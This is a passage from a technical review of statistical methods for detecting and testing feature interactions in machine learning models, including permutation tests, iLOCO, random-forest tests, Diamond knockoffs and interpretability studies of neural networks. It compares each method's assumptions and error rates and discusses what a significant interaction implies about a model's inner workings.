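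An interaction between the near-copies themselves is even harder to establish, because

x1x2 = (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2

The first part is additive. The second has a standard deviation of 0.007 in this example, so it takes about 80,000 cases to separate a true x1x2 from the best additive explanation by two standard errors. The interaction is also small when the queries are restricted to realistic inputs. If x1 and x2 never differ by more than 0.2, the double difference of x1x2 can't exceed 0.04.

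Even when features are correlated, whether two of them interact in a fixed model has a definite answer. The models f = x1x3 and f = x2x3 make almost the same predictions for real cases, but four queries are enough to distinguish them. If x1 and x3 move between −1 and 1 while x2 stays fixed, the double difference is 4 for the first model and 0 for the second. This is enough for an auditor of f, but a scientist cannot conclude from it that x1 is the feature that interacts in the target, because a model trained on another sample might have used x2.

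To find out which of the two near-copies interacts with x3 in the target, the scientist needs cases in which they differ, for example from an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Without such cases, it is better to test whether the near-copies as a group interact with x3. Hooker and Mentch similarly consider it most reliable to remove or permute correlated features together and then retrain. In the example, as long as the regression does not have to separate x1x3 from x2x3, 100 cases are enough to estimate the coefficient of x1x3 with a standard error of 0.1, which puts the true coefficient of 1 ten standard errors from zero.

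## Tests without a permutation null, and tests of many pairs

Building a null distribution by retraining the model can take hundreds of training runs. Tests can avoid this by estimating chance variation from other sources, such as the spread of results across held-out cases or across the trees of a forest. These tests are much faster, but most miss some of the variation that retraining would reveal.

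### Comparing two variances

Welchowski and Edelmann compare the variance of the model's predictions, f, with the variance of an additive version, g. To test whether x1 interacts with any other feature, g is the sum of the partial dependence on x1 and the partial dependence on all the other features, as in the one-against-all H-statistic. If x1 has no interactions, f and g differ only by a constant, so their variances are equal.

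Both variances come from the same cases, so a standard test for two independent samples would be wrong. The interaction difference test therefore uses the identity

Var(f) − Var(g) = Cov(f + g, f − g)

A covariance is an average of products, one for each case, so an ordinary test of a mean applies:

1. Train the model and estimate its partial dependence functions on the training data.
2. For each test case, compute f + g and f − g, and subtract from each its mean over the test cases.
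3. Multiply the two numbers for each case.
4. Divide the mean product by its standard error, and reject additivity at the 5 percent level if the result is more than 1.96 from zero.

For f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, with independent features equal to −1 or 1, g is x1 + x2 and the product for each case is 1 + 2x1 + 2x2. The product has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.83, so 100 test cases give a statistic of about 3.5. If both main effects were five times as large and the interaction were unchanged, the statistic would be only about 0.7. In simulations with one interaction and 1,000 test cases, Welchowski and Edelmann found that the statistic moved towards zero as they added features with main effects. With about 30 weakly correlated features, a quarter of the statistics were below zero.

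If f is not additive, a large enough test set will almost always lead to a rejection. The test is therefore informative about the target only if accidental interactions in f are too small for the test set to detect. For this reason, the proof assumes that the variance of f − g shrinks faster than 1 divided by the number of test cases. Welchowski and Edelmann expect this to hold for most models if the training set grows faster than the test set.

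The regression with a product term shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With equally large training and test sets, the test rejects a true null about 6.5 percent of the time. That rate rises to about 19 percent with ten times as many test cases as training cases, and to about 59 percent with a hundred times as many.

Welchowski and Edelmann used training and test sets of equal size in their simulations. For linear regressions with five features and 100 to 300 cases, the type I error stayed at 5 percent even when the features were strongly correlated. Power reached about 80 percent with at most 200 cases when correlations were low, and fell as correlations rose. However, in the null scenario they present, the fitted regression had no product terms involving the tested features. The difference f − g is therefore constant apart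 from rounding, so the result is weak evidence about models that learn accidental interactions.

They also simulated random forests, using a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features. The type I error was close to 5 percent with independent features. With dependent features it rose slightly as the sample grew, but only when they tested two or three features at once. Several hundred cases were enough for 80 percent power. The null data came from forests of one-split trees, and the fitted forests had the same specification, so these error rates may not hold for deeper trees either.

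A second version of the test checks whether f predicts the outcomes of the test cases with less error than g does. This version handles accidental interactions better, because they make predictions worse. If the target is x1 + x2 and the model has learned x1 + x2 + c·x1x2, the extra term raises the expected squared error by c², so a one-sided test will rarely reject. In simulations with a spline model that could learn pairwise interactions, the type I error was slightly below 5 percent. Power exceeded 80 percent with at least 100 cases, but noise made up only 5 percent of the outcome's variance.

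Welchowski and Edelmann warn that this version has no guaranteed error rate for the target. For example, suppose x2 is nearly a copy of x1, the target is x1², and the model has learned x1x2 instead. Then g is flat and f predicts far better than g, so the test would reject even though the target is additive.

### Leaving features out

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, also measure interaction by its effect on prediction error, but they retrain the model without the features. The name stands for "interaction leave-one-covariate-out". Let Δ1 be the increase in error when the model has to do without x1, Δ2 the increase without x2, and Δ12 the increase without both. Then

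iLOCO = Δ1 + Δ2 − Δ12

The simplest version works as follows:

1. Split the data in half and train four models on the first half: one with all the features, one without x1, one without x2 and one without either.
2. For each case in the second half, add the errors of the two models that lack one feature, then subtract the errors of the full model and of the model that lacks both.
3. Average the results and form a 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the average.

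Suppose the target is x1 + x2 + x1x2, with independent features equal to −1 or 1, and the error is squared error. The best model without x1 cannot capture the main effect of x1 or the product, so Δ1 is 2. Δ2 is also 2, and Δ12 is 3, so iLOCO is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the variance of the product.

Terms with three or more features count too if they contain both x1 and x2. Little and colleagues overlook this when they treat x1 and x2 as having no interaction in a simulation with a three-way product. The split-data version ranked this pair first about a quarter of the time, and they suggest that splitting the data made the results unstable. But all three pairs within the product have the same true iLOCO, so each should come first about a third of the time.

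Testing every pair of 20 features this way takes 211 models: the full model, 20 that lack one feature and 190 that lack two. A faster version trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features (a "minipatch"). The prediction without x1 is the average over the small models that did not use x1, so no further training is needed. But this version can only explain an ensemble of this kind. With ten features and two per minipatch, as in the main simulations, only one small model in 45 contains any given pair, so the ensemble captures interactions weakly.

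Little and colleagues report these computing times, in seconds, for all pairs:

| Cases and features | H-statistic | iLOCO, split data | iLOCO, minipatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 10 | 285 | 17 | 24 |
| 500 and 20 | 97,201 | 145 | 27 |
| 1,000 and 100 | over 6 days | 738 | 39 |
| 10,000 and 500 | over 6 days | 5,481 | 194 |

The comparison exaggerates iLOCO's speed advantage, because iLOCO ran on 11 processes in parallel and the H-statistic apparently did not. Between the first two rows, the number of predictions the H-statistic requires grows about 17-fold, but its computing time grew 340-fold, so an inefficient implementation probably slowed it too. Even so, iLOCO is much faster with hundreds of features.

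The confidence intervals are for the true value of iLOCO for the models trained on the data at hand. The split-data intervals account for random variation in the test cases, but not for how much the value would change if the models were trained on another sample. In simulations with a pair that does not interact, the split-data intervals reached their stated 90 percent coverage once the sample was large enough, and the minipatch intervals had slightly more than 90 percent coverage. With 50 repetitions per setting, the standard error of these coverage rates is about 4 percentage points.

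Correlation distorts iLOCO much as it distorts the permutation-based version. If the target is x1 + x2 and the features are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation r, iLOCO is −2r(1 + r), or about −3.4 when r = 0.9. Each feature can then largely replace the other, so removing one reduces accuracy only a little, but removing both eliminates nearly all of the model's predictive power. Little and colleagues therefore read a strongly negative value as a sign of two important, correlated features. In their simulations, iLOCO identified such pairs more reliably than the importance of each feature alone.

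However, a negative value does not rule out an interaction. For the target x1 + x2 + x1x2, with features equal to −1 or 1 and a correlation of 0.5, iLOCO is −0.75. Negative correlation can make iLOCO positive without an interaction. At a correlation of −0.5, the additive target x1 + x2 gives an iLOCO of 0.5. This may explain one of the top results in an analysis of car ratings, an interaction between "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car belongs to both categories, so the two columns are negatively correlated and the data contain no information about their joint effect.

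Little and colleagues published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Friedman and Popescu had tested interactions against a null distribution in 2008, and tests for random forests followed in 2014, although the 2025 version of Little and colleagues' paper describes the method as the first inference procedure for feature interactions.

### Using the variation among trees

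In the forest tests of Mentch and Hooker, the standard error includes the variation between training samples that the interaction difference test and iLOCO leave out. They train each tree on a random subsample of k cases. If k grows slowly enough compared with the number of training cases, n, the average prediction of many such trees is approximately normal. With m trees, its variance is approximately

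(k²/n)ζ1 + (1/m)ζk

ζk is the variance between individual trees, and its contribution shrinks to zero as the forest grows. ζ1 measures how much a single training case influences a tree's expected prediction, so the first term reflects the variance due to which cases ended up in the training sample. To estimate ζ1, Mentch and Hooker pick 50 training cases and grow 250 trees on subsamples that all include the first case, 250 on subsamples that all include the second, and so on. They average the predictions within each group of 250, and the variance of the 50 averages estimates ζ1. All 12,500 trees are also part of the forest, so the estimate requires no extra training.

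The test of whether a target with two features is additive uses the forest's predictions at the 16 combinations of four values of each feature. From each prediction, it subtracts the row mean and the column mean, then adds the overall mean. If the target is additive, the 16 remainders should differ from zero only by chance. The test combines them into one number, using their estimated variances and covariances, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. At the 5 percent level, it rejects additivity if the number exceeds 16.92. With more features, the grid has another dimension for the values of the others, so x1x3 + x2x3 correctly counts as additive in x1 and x2.

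For the target x1 + x2, with very little noise, the test falsely rejected additivity in 6.5 percent of simulations with 250 cases and 2.0 percent with 1,000. When the target also contained x1x2, the test detected the interaction at least 95 percent of the time. In further simulations with 500 cases, the false rejection rate never exceeded 1.4 percent for seven functions that satisfied the null hypothesis. Mentch and Hooker explain that forests with too few trees overestimate the variance. Because the test was conservative, it had less power. For the target x1x2, with features between 0 and 1, power was 100 percent when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but 70 percent at 0.25 and 8.5 percent at 0.5.

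A finer grid can reveal more, but power often drops with more than about 30 points because the covariances become hard to estimate. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), a review of inference with random forests, describes the same instability. Mentch and Hooker compress the remainders into about five random combinations, compute a p-value, repeat this with 1,000 sets of combinations and average the p-values. In the example with noise of 0.5, this raised power from 8.5 to 30.5 percent.

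The cutoff for the average, 0.485, is calculated as if the 1,000 p-values were independent, although they all come from the same forest. If the 81 independent contrasts in a 10-by-10 grid had known, equal variances, the average would vary about seven times as much as it would with independent p-values, and the test would reject a true null about 40 percent of the time. In simulations the rate never exceeded 6.6 percent, probably because overestimating the variances offsets this effect. A larger forest would estimate the variances better and could therefore make the test less reliable.

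In the wood thrush data, the original test gave a statistic of 41.0 for mercury and acid deposition, above its cutoff of 21.0, which supported the ornithologists' suspicion of an interaction. It also found an interaction between soil acidity and the other two pollutants. The test assumes that the forest has little systematic error at the grid points. Mentch and Hooker advise choosing points close to the data but away from the edges, which is difficult when features are strongly correlated.

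Another approach looks at which features appear together on the trees' decision paths. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2026, first released in December 2025), Vuk, Ihlo and Behr prove that this can identify interactions behind individual predictions, assuming the target is a sum of terms that switch on when certain features are all above or below thresholds.

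For example, suppose the target is 1 when x1 and x2 are both low, and 0 otherwise. A tree that splits on x1 first needs to split on x2 only in the low-x1 branch. If we choose a branch at random at each split, we take the low branch for both features a quarter of the time. The method multiplies this by 4, because the pair involves two binary choices, and gets 1. For "x1 is low" alone, the chance is 1/2 in trees that start with x1 and 1/4 in trees that start with x2. If half the trees start with each, doubling the average gives only 0.75. With an additive target, every path would split on both features, so "x1 is low" alone would score 1. The method keeps only the smallest sets that score close to 1, so it selects the pair for the first target and the separate features for the second. Of the selected sets, it then keeps those that also appear on the individual case's path in nearly all the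 trees.

The proof shows that the method finds exactly the right interactions with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, but it gives no p-value or error rate for a particular sample. It assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, and that no feature belongs to two interactions. In simulations with 20 features, the frequencies on individual paths were mostly close to 1 for interactions that were active in the given case and close to 0 for the others. For interactions of four features, using the individual paths sometimes worsened the results, because few training cases share such long paths.

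### Testing 190 pairs

With 20 features there are 190 pairs. If no pair interacts, testing each at the 5 percent level produces 9.5 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. The smallest p-value that B permutations can give is 1/(B + 1), so B must be at least 3,799. If each permutation requires retraining a model for ten minutes, this takes 26 days. Even then, a pair is significant only if its original score exceeds all 3,799 permuted scores.

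A single threshold based on the largest score takes far fewer models:

1. Train 99 models on artificial additive data, as in Friedman and Popescu's procedure.
2. Score all 190 pairs in each model and keep only the largest score.
3. Sort the 99 largest scores in increasing order and take the 95th as the threshold.
4. Flag every pair whose score in the original model exceeds the threshold.

If no pair interacts and the artificial data imitate the real source well, the largest original score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The chance of any false positive is therefore at most 5 percent. The threshold also reflects dependence between scores. If many pairs tend to score high in the same models, the largest score varies less than it would among 190 independent scores, and the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's.

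This works well only if the scores are comparable across pairs. The pairwise H-statistic is a poor choice because its high values for irrelevant pairs would raise the threshold close to 1. Even without the denominator, pairs with strong main effects may have larger accidental interactions than others. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each score by that pair's average score over all 100 models, including the original.

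The guarantee can fail for the remaining pairs when some pairs do interact. As with PINT, the retrained models lack the real interactions, so the threshold does not account for accidental interactions that the real ones create.

Analysts who can tolerate some false positives often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the flagged pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × 0.05/190, and flags the i pairs with the smallest p-values. If ten pairs have strong interactions, p-values of about 0.0026 are small enough to flag all ten, and 379 permutations can produce p-values that small. The standard guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent.

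### Knockoffs for pairs

Diamond controls the false discovery rate without p-values, by using knockoff features as the comparison. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) had developed a knockoff method for neural networks. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) then introduced Diamond for many kinds of models. Diamond appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, according to UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*.

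The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a knockoff of every feature and train one model on the originals and knockoffs together.
2. Compute an interaction score for every pair, including pairs that contain knockoffs.
3. Remove from each score the part that the importance of the two individual features predicts.
4. Choose a threshold at which the estimated false discovery rate is acceptable, and report the pairs of original features above it.

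The third step is needed because common interaction scores are higher for two important features than for two unimportant ones, even if neither pair interacts. Knockoffs are unimportant by construction, so pairs that contain them would score too low for a fair comparison. Diamond fits a smooth additive regression that predicts a pair's score from the importance of its two features, and uses the residual as the corrected score.

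For the fourth step, Diamond estimates the number of false pairs above the threshold by counting the pairs above it that contain exactly one knockoff and subtracting those that contain two. Suppose x1 and x2 are both irrelevant. Replacing one or both with knockoffs gives two pairs with one knockoff and one pair with two. If each is as likely as the original pair to exceed the threshold, the expected difference is 2 − 1 = 1 for each false original pair above the threshold. If 20 original pairs, 5 pairs with one knockoff and 1 pair with two exceed the threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is (5 − 1)/20, or 20 percent.

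Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten simulated functions with 30 features, of which 10 affected the outcome. Each dataset had 20,000 cases, half of them for training. With a target of 20 percent, Diamond controlled the false discovery rate for every type of model, including neural networks and boosted trees. The rate was often below the target, so Diamond lost some power. Without the third step, the rate was too high.

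The rate was also too high when they computed p-values with Cui and colleagues' permutation procedure for neural networks and then applied Benjamini–Hochberg or a stricter correction that allows any dependence among the p-values. The permutation procedure had controlled false positives in data without interactions, but the new simulations contained many real interactions, which an additive null distribution leaves out.

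Diamond's control of the false discovery rate depends on the corrected scores of false pairs and knockoff pairs having similar distributions. Simulations support this assumption, but there is no proof that the regression in the third step achieves it in general. Chen and colleagues report that Diamond still worked with invalid knockoffs, which they made by permuting each feature separately. But they appear to have drawn the simulated features independently, and permuted copies of independent features are valid knockoffs. The experiment therefore does not show that Diamond works with invalid knockoffs when features are correlated.

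The results on real data are encouraging but harder to judge. Chen and colleagues used 36 measurements of protein binding and DNA packaging to predict which of 7,809 fruit fly DNA sequences activate genes in the early embryo. For all but one type of model, three to five of Diamond's top five pairs were known physical interactions, compared with none for the permutation methods. In data on 442 diabetes patients, Diamond selected an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides for three types of models, but other pairs for a transformer. Chen and colleagues cite studies that associate both measurements with diabetes as support, but two main effects would explain those associations equally well. They acknowledge that Diamond cannot tell a direct interaction from one that arises because both features interact with a third.

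### Approximate p-values and a comparison

SAILS, which tests the trained model, also corrects for multiple tests. It combines each feature's p-values across the intervals of x1 with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 combine to about 0.004. SAILS then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the features. Heiß and colleagues call the p-values a heuristic, partly because the standard F-test does not account for the penalty on the curves.

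SAILS can also miss interactions among three features. If f = x1x2x3, the slope along x1 is x2x3. When x2 and x3 are independent and average zero, no sum of separate curves in x2 and x3 can predict this slope. Heiß and colleagues therefore recommend checking how much of the variation in the slopes the curves explain. A poor fit suggests that f contains higher-order interactions.

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones.

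| Method | Hypothesis or question | Retraining | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-difference queries | f is additive in the pair | None | Deterministic output and realistic inputs | A counterexample, or a limit on how common violations are |
| Friedman and Popescu | The target is additive | Full model on each artificial dataset | Accurate additive fit and equal noise | P-value for each score |
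| PINT | The feature has no interactions in the target | Full model on each permuted dataset | Losing the main effects does not lower the null scores | List of features |
| Permutation within classes | Groups of features are independent within each class | Classifier on each permuted dataset | Dependence within classes reflects interaction | P-value for each grouping |
| Interaction difference | The feature has no interactions in the target | None | Accidental interactions are too small for the test set to detect | P-value |
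| Interaction difference with outcomes | Interactions in f do not improve its predictions | None | For conclusions about the target, accurate main effects in f | P-value |
| iLOCO | The pair's interaction does not improve predictions | Models without one or both features, or one minipatch ensemble | Weak correlation between the two features | Confidence interval |
| Mentch and Hooker | The target is additive on a grid | None beyond a forest of subsampled trees | Little systematic error at the grid points | P-value |
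| Vuk and colleagues | Which interactions are active in a given case? | None beyond one forest | Threshold effects, independent features and no overlap | List of interactions without p-values |
| Diamond | Which pairs interact in the target? | One model with knockoffs | False pairs and knockoff pairs have similar scores | List of pairs with an estimated false discovery rate |
| SAILS | Which features interact with x1 in f? | None | Mostly pairwise interactions and weak correlation | Approximate p-values |

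## What a significant interaction shows about how a model works

A significant interaction score describes a model's inputs and outputs, but analysts often take it to show how the model works inside. The inference runs through four claims:

1. The score exceeds its null distribution.
2. The prediction function, f, is non-additive in the two features.
3. The model uses the two features jointly.
4. Some component inside the model combines them.

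With some statistics, but not all, a high score shows that f is non-additive. PINT's statistic, the mean squared double difference and the numerator of the H-statistic are zero for every additive f, so for a deterministic model any value above rounding error shows non-additivity, even if it falls in the middle of the null distribution. A small p-value adds evidence about the target function. Tests based on accuracy are less specific, because permuting features within classes can give a small p-value for two correlated features even when the log-odds are exactly linear in them.

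### The scale of the output

A classifier with additive log-odds can still have an interaction in its predicted probabilities, and the sign of that interaction can vary from case to case. Suppose each of two risk factors adds 2 to the log-odds. The double difference in probability then depends on the starting log-odds, which the other features determine:

| Starting log-odds | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Double difference |
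|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

All three rows can come from one model that only adds the two factors' effects on the log-odds. On the probability scale, the factors seem to reinforce each other for low-risk people and to substitute for each other for high-risk people. The sign of the interaction changes because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steepest at 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1.

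Turning probabilities into decisions can also create an interaction. If the log-odds are −3 with neither factor and each factor adds 2, they are −1 with one factor and 1 with both. A lender that rejects applicants with a probability above 0.5 would reject only those with both factors, so the decisions follow a logical AND even though the log-odds are additive.

The natural scale for studying a model's mechanism is the one on which the model adds up its parts. For logistic regression, boosted trees and most neural networks with a yes-or-no outcome, this is the log-odds. A random forest usually averages its trees' votes or class shares, so its scale is the probability. Models with several classes compute one score per class, then convert the scores to probabilities together. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one class's score can contain an interaction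 that affects no prediction. Testing the difference between two classes' scores avoids this problem.

The relevant scale may differ from the model's own. If a lender sets interest rates in proportion to the predicted probability of default, an interaction on the probability scale changes how much interest an applicant with both risk factors pays.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers a hypothetical memory experiment with delays of 5 and 20 seconds. Recall falls more with the longer delay in one condition than in the other, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster in that condition. But recall probability only indirectly reflects the quality of the stored information. Loftus draws four curves that could relate the two. Converting the same recall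 data to information quality preserves the interaction with two of the curves, removes it with another, and reverses it with the last.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed don't save equal amounts of time. The researchers gave 100 psychology students and academics a questionnaire containing an interaction that a change of scale could remove, and only four recognised the problem. They also classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal, and only four were clearly of the kind that no change of scale can remove.

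In a crossover interaction, the direction of one feature's effect depends on the other feature. If x1 raises the prediction when x2 is low and lowers it when x2 is high, it still does so after any increasing transformation of the predictions, because these transformations preserve order. When each feature has two values and neither feature's effect is zero or changes direction, some increasing transformation makes the four predictions additive. For example, the predictions 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a double difference of 6, but mapping 10 to 4 and leaving the others unchanged reduces it to zero.

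The function x1 + x2 + x1x2, with features equal to −1 or 1, is a borderline case. Raising x1 has no effect when x2 = −1 and adds 4 when x2 = 1, and no increasing transformation of the output can make the two effects equal. If the coefficient of x1x2 were 0.99, raising x1 would add 0.02 when x2 = −1, and a transformation could remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues put borderline cases in a separate category because experiments can rarely establish that an effect is exactly zero, though a few queries are enough to establish this for a deterministic model.

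Analysts of trained models also have an advantage over psychologists, who cannot observe the quality of a memory. Analysts know the formula that relates log-odds to probabilities, so they can test for an interaction on both scales and report both results.

### Interactions that averaging hides

An analyst can also miss an interaction by averaging over a third feature that reverses it. Let f = x1x2x3, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

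| x1, x2 | f when x3 = −1 | f when x3 = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, the partial dependence on x1 and x2, is flat even though the double difference is −4 when x3 = −1 and 4 when x3 = 1. The numerator and denominator of the pairwise H-statistic are both zero, so H² is undefined. If x3 equals 1 in 51 percent of cases instead of 50, the partial dependence becomes 0.02x1x2 and H² becomes 1. In the balanced case, the one-against-all H² is 1 for every feature, which shows that each feature interacts with something.

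x1 and x2 interact here by the definition of additivity, so Chen and colleagues count all three pairs in such a product as real interactions when they measure Diamond's accuracy.

Averages of a single feature's effect can mislead in the same way. In the bicycle rental data that Herbinger and colleagues analyse, hour of day affects predicted rentals differently on working days than on other days. The average curve over all days shows neither pattern accurately, a problem they call aggregation bias.

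### Different networks with the same predictions

Once an analyst has established that f is additive or non-additive on a suitable scale, the remaining question is what this implies about the model's parts. Friedman and Popescu's observation that rules involving both features can cancel applies to neural networks too. Consider a network with two hidden units, each of which adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero:

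| x1, x2 | Unit A: max(0, x1 + x2) | Unit B: max(0, −x1 − x2) | f = A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Double difference | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both units combine the two features non-additively, but f is x1 + x2 at every input. Another network can compute exactly the same function with four units, two that receive only x1 and two that receive only x2:

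f = max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, −x2)

No number of queries can distinguish the two networks, so an additive f does not show that a model keeps the features apart internally.

Knowing that f is non-additive also doesn't show how the model computes it. For example, a network could compute the product x1x2 as [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²]/4, using two squaring units that each receive both features. It could also compute the product as [(x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²]/2, using three squaring units, only one of which receives both features.

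He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found such differences among 30 recurrent networks trained to report whether a sequence of binary digits so far contains an odd or even number of ones. This task is a pure interaction, because if the digits are coded as −1 and 1, the answer for three digits is x1x2x3, apart from its sign. All 30 networks were right every time. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of a set of units with the activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that worked more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

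The same paper constructs two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities at a given delay after the input. Experiments that only set the input and read that output cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### What a non-additive function rules out

Testing only a model's inputs and outputs can still rule out some mechanisms. Suppose a network's output f is the sum of two parts, one that never receives x1 and one that never receives x2. Then f has the form g(x1, z) + h(x2, z), where z is the other features, so it is additive in x1 and x2. If f is not additive, the network cannot have this design, and at least one nonlinear operation must depend on both features.

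The size of the interaction also constrains the units inside the model. The double difference of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the double differences. In the two-unit network, this sum is 2 − 2 = 0. In a more general case, the output f might be a weighted sum of ten units, with no weight larger than 1 in size. If f then has a double difference of 4, at least one unit must have a double difference of at least 0.4 in size. An analyst with access to the units can compute each one's share exactly.

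A significant interaction may come from a trivial operation, such as the conversion from log-odds to probabilities. Many transformers also rescale their internal activity to a standard size before computing the output. The scaling factor depends on all the inputs, so two otherwise separate pathways can interact there. A crossover interaction, in which the direction of one feature's effect depends on the other feature's value, is more informative. It can't occur if separate pathways for x1 and x2 meet only in one increasing conversion at the end, so it shows that the network combines the features in some other way.

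### Tracing interactions inside networks

Several studies from 2026 examine networks' internal activity to find the source of an interaction between inputs. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) ran TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, on data in which the outcome is a·b + c. They trained linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a·b well from the middle layers and less well from the last one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN computes the product first and adds c later.

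The probes do not establish this order. If the activity contains both the final answer and c, a linear probe can obtain a·b by subtraction, even if the network never represents the product separately. By layer 5, other probes in the same study could read c and, for an outcome of the same form, the final answer. A stronger test would alter the supposed representation of a·b and check whether the prediction changes by the expected amount.

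*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies the functional ANOVA decomposition to a language model's internal activity. In one prompt, the model must complete a sentence stating that the time between January and March is the same as the time between May and another month. The correct answer, July, depends on all three given months. In the middle layers, the pair term for the first two months varies with the gap between them. The three-way term has no clear structure until layer 17, and from layer 18 it varies with the answer. This order is consistent with the model finding the gap first and then adding it to the third month.

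In other cases the interaction builds up over many layers. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures how far a language model's representation of a word in a grammatical class departs from the sum of a word effect and a class effect. The measure was at most 0.009 at the input layer in every model and between 0.05 and 0.24 at the deepest layer.

Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) connect an interaction in the predictions to a particular route through the network in *The Standardization Trap*. They study five models like TabPFN, which take the labels of the known rows as inputs. For house prices, for example, one can so ask whether the price of one house changes how much weight the model gives to the price of another.

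The second derivative of the network's function with respect to two labels can be large even when the labels do not interact in its predictions. The software rescales the labels to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives them, so the network never receives a set of labels in which only one has changed. Its function could therefore contain a term that is zero for every set of rescaled labels but has large second derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues remove the part of the second derivatives that such terms can produce, and then the part that could come from transforming each label separately.

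On average, 63 percent of the curvature left after the first correction could not come from separate transformations. On two datasets, this share was at least 29 percent for every prediction by a trained model and at most 3.4 percent for copies with random weights, so the interaction comes mostly from training. Attention scores determine how much each row contributes. When the researchers recomputed the derivatives and treated these scores as constants, the measured interaction fell by 85 percent on average.

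This locates most of the interaction in the attention scores but does not identify the computation. Nguyen and colleagues list three computations that would fit the results: the model may infer the type of task from all the labels, it may reweight similar rows according to their labels, or its representation of each row may depend on the labels. The results also do not show that the interaction improves accuracy, because treating the scores as constants changes only the derivatives and not the predictions.

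The search for a single component responsible for an interaction can also fail because no such component exists. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer with units that compute soft versions of a logical AND. Removing any single unit had almost no effect in any layer. In the first layer, about 180 units computed nearly the same thing, while in deep layers the computation was spread over many different units. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these two arrangements.

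### Interactions between components

Researchers also say that two components of a network interact when removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. This is also a double difference, but it involves changes to the network rather than to the input. Either kind of interaction can occur without the other. In the two-unit network, for example, removing both units changes the output by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each alone, although each unit combines both features.

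Components often interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Removing one early component lowered the model's preference for correct years by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each component partly compensates when only the other is removed.

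*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests the same model on a task where it must choose between two names. When the three attention heads that mainly supply the correct name were removed, that name's lead over the wrong one fell from 2.57 by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. The effects of removing the main and backup heads together were far from additive, while those of removing a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive.

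The method of intervention affects what such experiments find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and adders. If both inputs of an OR gate are on, switching one off changes nothing, so an experimenter who only switches components off will miss the gate. Likewise, if both inputs of an AND gate are off, switching one on changes nothing. An adder responds in both experiments. The strength of the intervention also matters. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports an interaction of 2.01 between two components of a DNA sequence model when both are removed completely, and 0.05 when both are partly suppressed.

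### Significance, size and equally accurate models

A significant interaction can be tiny, like the one that contributed a millionth of the variance of f. With enough data, a test will detect almost any interaction. In the regression with a product term, fitted to balanced features with a noise standard deviation of 1, a product coefficient of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero with 40,000 cases. If both main effects are 1, it explains only 0.005 percent of the target's variance. Most readers will therefore find the interaction's size, in the units of the outcome, more useful than its p-value. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found label interactions in all five models, but a fixed set of weights for the labels reproduced a median of 72 percent of the variation in the models' predictions.

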